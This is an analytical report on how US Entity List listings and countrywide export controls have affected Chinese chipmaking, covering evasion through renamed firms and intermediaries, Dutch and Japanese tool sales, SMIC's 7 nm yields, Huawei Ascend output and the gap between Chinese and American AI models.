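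A listed company can also change its name or set up a new firm. According to Koren and Spicher, BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company had renamed itself. McGuire (2025) says in *Protecting the Foundation* that the chip company GTX Semiconductor exists to get around the listing of its parent, the research organisation ICRD.

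### Huawei's chips from TSMC

The foreign direct product rule was meant to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips, but it depends on the supplier knowing where the chips are going. TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs, so a customer that hides its connection to Huawei can place an order that looks legal.

Patel and colleagues say Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC in this way. They say the orders went through Sophgo, a chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency hardware company Bitmain, and through other established Chinese design firms. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. The chips included processors for Huawei's Ascend line of AI accelerators. In early November 2024, the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips for AI applications to China.

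In October 2024, Patel and colleagues thought the volume TSMC supplied was small next to SMIC's production of Ascend chips. Two months later, CSIS gave the TSMC supply more weight, arguing that Nvidia's competition in China had come from Huawei's designs combined with Taiwanese manufacturing and South Korean memory, and that the controls would have done more if Washington had stopped the orders sooner. The case is more a failure of enforcement than of coverage, because the rule already required a licence for such chips.

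### Dutch and Japanese toolmakers

ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan generally don't need American permission to ship equipment from their home countries to listed Chinese firms. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to firms that Washington had already restricted, and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Their combined sales to such firms had more than tripled since 2022. The three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, together sold these firms $786 million of equipment in 2024.

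The committee gives inconsistent figures for such sales by American companies. They fell 56 percent from 2022 to 2024 according to the main text, but rose 16 percent according to a footnote. The gap between American and foreign companies in 2024 is large either way.

Only part of that gap is business American companies lost to foreign rivals. ASML mainly sells lithography machines, which the American toolmakers don't make, so SMIC would probably have bought them from ASML even without a listing. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam, so its $1.23 billion is a better guide to how much foreign companies could have taken from them.

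ASML's sales also show what happens when governments restrict a machine only for certain buyers. Its NXT:1980i, an older DUV model, can produce 7 nm chips, though probably with low yields. Washington required a licence to send it to a few advanced plants, but other Chinese factories could still buy it. Chinese orders for the model nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024, while orders for two newer models fell to zero after the Dutch government restricted them for the whole country. In 2024 China took 70 percent of the immersion DUV machines that ASML sold, up from 26 percent in 2022. (Immersion machines are the most capable DUV type.)

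American staff can't service equipment at advanced Chinese plants without a licence, but Dutch and Japanese staff largely can. McGuire argues that China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help.

The committee complained that the law allowed the sales. It did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law, and its investigation did not examine whether the companies had complied with export controls. Each company said that it complied or had adequate procedures for doing so.

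### Proposals for closing the gaps

Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that the main problem is speed. The US government has shown that it can update its chip controls about once a year, he says, while Chinese companies respond much faster. He would accept simpler rules if they came sooner and changed more often. He also criticised BIS for not including CXMT when it added companies to the Entity List in December 2024.

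McGuire, a former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, thinks Chinese companies build plants and create subsidiaries too quickly for any list to keep up. He would list every parent and subsidiary of the leading Chinese chipmakers, but his main proposal is to ban the sale to anyone in China of any machine that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size all advanced plants use. Sellers would no longer need to work out who was behind an order or which chips the buyer meant to make.

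The House Select Committee on the CCP wants the same countrywide ban and a longer Entity List. Under its proposal, BIS would automatically list any Chinese company that makes logic chips at 45 nm or below. The current threshold is about 16 nm. If the Netherlands and Japan refused to match the US restrictions, the US would impose them through the foreign direct product rule.

Patel and colleagues agree that regulators should treat Chinese chip plants as interchangeable, but would leave some equipment uncontrolled. They would let Western companies keep competing to sell machines that Chinese toolmakers can already make or soon will. For technologies that are harder to make, they want the US and its allies to act together, because a US-only ban would shift sales to Tokyo Electron and other non-American suppliers.

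Critics of a wider ban expect it to push more customers towards Chinese toolmakers, as earlier controls did. The committee replies that these toolmakers learn by working with busy chip plants, and that a broad ban would leave them with fewer such plants and force them to develop replacements for every kind of foreign machine at once. Chinese toolmakers grew under the narrower controls, but those controls left Chinese plants with enough foreign equipment to keep expanding, so that growth doesn't show which side is right about a broad ban.

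Allied governments are another obstacle. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in 2024, it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Removing the exemption would close the largest remaining gap, but Patel and colleagues say it would seriously harm diplomatic relations. Japan may also have influenced the list. CSIS cites an unconfirmed report in the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes that Tokyo argued forcefully against listing CXMT, a major buyer of equipment.

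Companies can evade countrywide rules too. CXMT's memory process fell under the October 2022 controls, but a new measurement method in the 2023 rules put it just outside the limit. CXMT then renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm, according to Patel and colleagues. Lists also have a practical advantage over rules that depend on what a buyer plans to make, because an exporter or a small foreign licensing office can check a buyer's name more easily than its plans.

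### The affiliates rule and the pause in listings

In September 2025, BIS tried to deal with unlisted subsidiaries through its affiliates rule. The rule extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed firms, which added an estimated 20,000 companies in China, according to Koren and Spicher.

The affiliates rule would also have made compliance harder. Suppliers can check a customer's name against a list, but under the rule they would have had to trace the customer's shareholders and add up the stakes of any that were listed. The rule would still have missed some substitutes, because it covers companies that a listed firm owns but not sister companies whose common owner is unlisted, or friendly firms with no ownership link. For this reason, the House Select Committee on the CCP wanted a lower ownership threshold for affiliates of Chinese chipmakers.

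China retaliated, and the rule barely took effect. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year and paused other export control actions affecting China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by two months and gave no policy reason.

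The pause also held up ordinary listings. In June 2026, the backlog of companies approved for listing but not yet added included at least 75 Chinese firms in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and AI models, according to a Reuters source quoted in Malay Mail. DeepSeek and CXMT were both in the backlog.

People familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. China controls much of the supply of rare earth minerals, which American defence, car and chip companies need. BIS did not explain the delay publicly, saying only that it uses "many policy and enforcement tools", including the list. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool.

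The delay mattered mainly for goods outside the countrywide controls. It gave the companies time to stockpile those goods, especially after Reuters published two of their names.

In November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies. None of the seven has an address in China, so their listing doesn't show that BIS had resumed listing companies there. The American inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024, according to Pereira's *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns*. Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list in June 2025, 17 months before BIS acted, and BIS acted only after a political scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Before the listing, Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would have forced BIS to decide within 30 days.

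McGuire objected that the Megaspeed entries lacked the usual footnote extending a listing to foreign-made goods that contain US technology. A BIS spokesman replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever it was made. If BIS is right, the missing footnote matters only for goods other than advanced AI chips.

A few days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) had also introduced controls that do not depend on naming companies. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. It also makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to get advanced chips from a foreign foundry without a licence, which is how Huawei had obtained its processors from TSMC.

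## What China could still make: 7 nm chips, Ascend processors and AI models

While Huawei was getting AI processors from TSMC through intermediaries, it was moving its phone chips to SMIC. On August 29, 2023, it launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with the Kirin 9000S, a processor that HiSilicon designed and SMIC made at 7 nm. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China at the time, and Chinese state media declared American sanctions a failure. BIS had written SMIC's listing to keep the company from making chips at 10 nm and below, so the Kirin 9000S became the most cited evidence in the dispute over whether the listings worked.

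### What the Kirin 9000S showed

The listing had already failed in that aim before the phone appeared. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022 and possibly a year earlier, according to CSIS. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* describes one of them, a Bitcoin-mining chip called MinerVa. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense on-chip memory. SMIC had been developing N+2, the improved process it used for the Kirin, since at least early 2020, and its 14 nm line already had nearly all the necessary equipment.

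The Kirin can also be read as a sign of how late SMIC was. TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips by 2018, and Huawei sold a phone with one that year, so SMIC took about five years longer to make a comparable processor. The listing can't explain all of that delay, because SMIC was already far behind when BIS listed it in December 2020. It had begun commercial 14 nm production only in 2019, after TSMC had reached 7 nm.

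SMIC's capacity can also be compared with its own plans, but the evidence conflicts. In early 2020 the company expected its 14 nm plant in Shanghai to reach 35,000 wafers a month by the end of 2022, and CSIS thinks it probably did. But one of CSIS's industry sources said in 2023 that this plant and SMIC's 7 nm plant had a combined capacity of 35,000 wafers a month, about a third of it for 7 nm. That would put the 14 nm plant about a third below its target. Even if it did fall short, the countrywide controls of October 2022 could be part of the reason.

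The evidence that the list held Huawei back is stronger. In 2020 Huawei and Apple were among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, SemiAnalysis). After the foreign direct product rule ended that business, Huawei bought 4G-only processors from Qualcomm and then went back to 7 nm for the Kirin 9000S. Xiaomi and Oppo, Chinese phone makers without a listing like Huawei's, were still using TSMC for their phone processors in 2025 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). Countrywide controls can't explain the difference, because they apply to Xiaomi and Oppo too.

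Huawei also lost access to American chip design software. In 2025 the US restricted sales of this software to China more broadly and lifted those restrictions within two months, but Huawei still can't buy it because it is on the Entity List. CSIS thought Huawei had most likely designed the Kirin 9000S with pirated American tools, while Ahmad and Wagner credit Chinese tools. Losing the software did little visible damage to Huawei's design work. CSIS judged the chip at least equal to the best Western designs of the 7 nm generation.

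### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

EUV machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm, while SMIC's DUV machines use 193 nm light. A layer of water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image, but one exposure still can't print the finest lines of a 7 nm chip. SMIC therefore uses multi-patterning, which builds up the pattern in several stages.

In one version, the machine prints a row of widely spaced lines. The chipmaker coats the sides of each line with a thin film and then removes the line, which leaves two thin lines in its place. Repeating the process gives four. From cross-sections of a recent SMIC chip, Ahmad and Wagner infer that the company prints lines 128 nm apart and ends up with lines 32 nm apart.

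Every extra stage takes time and can introduce errors. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese plants need 1.5 to 2 times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV.

TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, so lacking EUV doesn't explain why SMIC reached 7 nm late. CSIS thinks SMIC mainly needed more experience with equipment it already had. EUV matters more for later generations. When the Kirin 9000S appeared, no major international chipmaker had mass-produced 5 nm chips without EUV. SMIC had planned to develop an EUV process with European research labs, but the Dutch government ended that plan by refusing to license the machines. The Entity List is therefore mostly not the cause of SMIC's difficulties beyond 7 nm.

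SMIC has kept improving its DUV processes. Huawei used N+2 again for the Kirin 9010 and 9020, then moved to a newer process, N+3, for the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV. But TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports that N+3 remains well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Huawei's best phone chip of 2025 was made on a less advanced process than its best chip of 2020.

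The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as three-year-old Android flagships, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to Huawei's core designs and partly to SMIC's process. They also report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, on government orders. If Hua Hong masters these processes, restrictions on SMIC alone will matter less.

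### Yield and cost

CSIS's industry sources put SMIC's 7 nm yield at roughly 50 percent in 2023. TSMC had reached 76 percent in 2017, also without EUV. The comparison is rough, because larger chips have lower yields and CSIS doesn't give the chip sizes for the two figures.

Gregory Allen's 2023 analysis for CSIS includes a calculation of how many phone chips SMIC could make if its 7 nm plant reached its planned capacity of 35,000 wafers a month, with 550 chips on each wafer and no defects:

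35,000 × 12 × 550 = 231 million chips a year.

At 50 percent yield, the total is about 115 million chips. If only a third of the 35,000 wafers were 7 nm, as the industry source said, the total falls below 40 million. Allen assumes a price of $10,000 per wafer, similar to what Apple paid TSMC. Each working chip would then cost $18 at full yield, $24 at 76 percent and $36 at 50 percent. Huawei could absorb that difference on an expensive phone.

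Low yield does much more harm to AI chips because they are larger. The simplest model assumes that defects fall at random and that a single defect ruins a die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer:

yield = exp(−*A* × *D*),

where *A* is the die's area in square centimetres and *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI, a research group, gives an area of 137 mm² for the Kirin 9020. Huawei's AI chips each contain two processor dies, of about 665 mm² each in the Ascend 910C and about 400 mm² in the newer Ascend 950. If half the Kirins work, *D* is about 0.51. If 70 percent work, which Epoch AI assumes in an example of its own, *D* is about 0.26.

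| Die | Yield if half the Kirins work | Yield if 70 percent of Kirins work |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020, 137 mm² | 50 percent | 70 percent |
| Ascend 950, 400 mm² | 13 percent | 35 percent |
| Ascend 910C, 665 mm² | 3 percent | 18 percent |

If SMIC's yield on phone chips rises from 50 to 70 percent, it gets 40 percent more working phone chips per wafer, but the same improvement in its process gives it about five times as many working 910C dies. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950.

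The model probably overestimates the losses on large dies. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any. Designers can also add spare circuits, or sell a chip with its faulty part switched off. But the model leaves out dies that work too slowly and chips that fail during packaging, and it assumes that SMIC makes phone and AI chips equally well.

More recent yield figures are less reliable than the one from 2023. For SMIC's 5 nm process, the American Enterprise Institute cites estimates of yields as low as 20 percent and costs 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's. Wccftech reported a tipster's claim that 5 nm yields were 60 to 70 percent, which another tipster said was made up. 3DTested reports that a TechInsights analyst who studied the Kirin 9030 expects "significant yield challenges" with N+3 because its wires are so close together, but gives no percentage. For the 7 nm generation,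 Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that a finished Ascend takes about eight months to make, compared with three for a similar chip at TSMC.

SMIC is nevertheless profitable. Eastland (2026) reports in *是时候重估中芯国际了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, that SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 34 percent higher than a year earlier, its gross margin was 30 percent, and its plants ran at 97 percent of capacity. But most of this business is in older types of chips, and SMIC's average price per wafer in the first half of the year was less than a quarter of TSMC's. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, argues that US sanctions have given SMIC a captive market for AI chips. That benefit comes mainly from the countrywide limits on Nvidia's sales.

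### How many Ascend chips, and how good

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. It estimates that Huawei's chips will have as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million. Huawei's total computing power would be slightly under 4 percent of Nvidia's, because it would make a quarter as many chips, each with about 15 percent as much computing power on average.

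The Ascend 950 has about half the theoretical arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 at FP8, a number format common in AI work. Huawei probably gets less out of its chips in practice because its software is less mature. It tries to compensate by linking more chips together, up to 8,192 in a system due in late 2026, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But Huawei hasn't published the network measurements needed to judge how well such a large system works.

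The American Enterprise Institute forecasts that China will be able to print millions of advanced dies in 2026, but estimates its current capacity at only 1 to 2 percent of that of the US-led chip industry. The two figures are compatible. Each Ascend contains two dies, so 1.5 million chips require 3 million dies. The institute's percentage is lower than Epoch AI's, but it compares China with a whole industry, while Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia alone.

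The institute also calculates that the roughly 90 immersion DUV machines China bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm wafers, apparently per year. This figure is harder to accept because it is a theoretical limit for one type of machine, and a plant needs many others. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year.

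Even that much smaller capacity should be enough for Huawei. At the 35 percent yield in the table, a wafer gives about 60 working Ascend 950 dies, ignoring waste at the edge. Three million dies would take about 7 percent of SMIC's advanced wafers, or 18 percent at the lower yield. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) nevertheless describes SMIC's capacity as the more immediate constraint on China's AI chips. That may be true for Huawei's smaller rivals, which have to compete with it for wafers, or SMIC's real capacity may be lower than the forecast.

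Both Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues identify high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main constraint for Huawei. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 depends on several sources of memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

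The smuggling figures are especially uncertain. Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung's products, and calls the result speculative.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to supply enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's later figure. But they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for running leading models on a large scale, and Huawei later designed the 950PR to use it. That chip is for processing users' prompts, which depends less on memory speed than generating answers does.

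The memory shortage is mainly an effect of the countrywide restriction of December 2024, rather than the Entity List. The foreign direct product rule should have kept Samsung's HBM away from Huawei, but Samsung sold the memory to other Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month before the countrywide restriction took full effect, and Huawei has been using up the stockpile since. The list matters more for the processor dies, because it cut Huawei off from legal production at TSMC.

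Huawei says its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that, at the event where it announced this date, Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Huawei also claims to outsell Nvidia in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026), but Nvidia is largely shut out of that market, so its lower sales are little evidence of the quality of Huawei's chips.

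### From chips to AI models

Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's, but Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Both gaps would be larger if they included American companies' unreleased models.

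One reason for the difference is that Chinese developers don't rely only on Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues report that in 2025 DeepSeek still used Western chips to generate most of its answers to users. Its models are therefore poor evidence that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's.

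A chip shortage also tends to limit serving users more than training models. A developer with half as many chips can often still train the same model by taking about twice as long or using more efficient methods, but serving ten times as many users at once takes roughly ten times as much computing power. A company can therefore match its rivals on benchmarks and still be unable to serve as many customers. The American Enterprise Institute argues that Chinese developers are in this position because China makes far too few chips for them to offer their models to the global public.

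Some Chinese companies expect a shortage. According to Eastland, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has suggested the company may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 because it fears it won't be able to buy enough chips. His suggestion followed the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, not an addition to the Entity List.

Patel and colleagues go further, claiming that without the controls Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and DeepSeek would have released its next models by September 2025. The production figure depends on SMIC devoting all its advanced capacity to Ascends. It is also a poor measure of the computing power China lost, because without the controls many Chinese companies would have bought Nvidia chips instead. The claim about DeepSeek is plausible, given its trouble with Huawei's chips, but it concerns the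 controls as a whole rather than the Entity List alone.

Comparing Zhipu, which BIS listed in January 2025, with DeepSeek and Moonshot, which it has not listed, gives only weak evidence of how a listing affects an AI developer. The main reason is that the countrywide controls on Nvidia's chips apply to all three. Zhipu's listing adds restrictions on ordinary American software and equipment, which probably matter much less to an AI developer than chips do. Moonshot had China's leading open-weight model in December 2026, as one would expect if the listing had held Zhipu back, but three companies are too few to separate the effect of the listing from differences in staff, funding and research choices.
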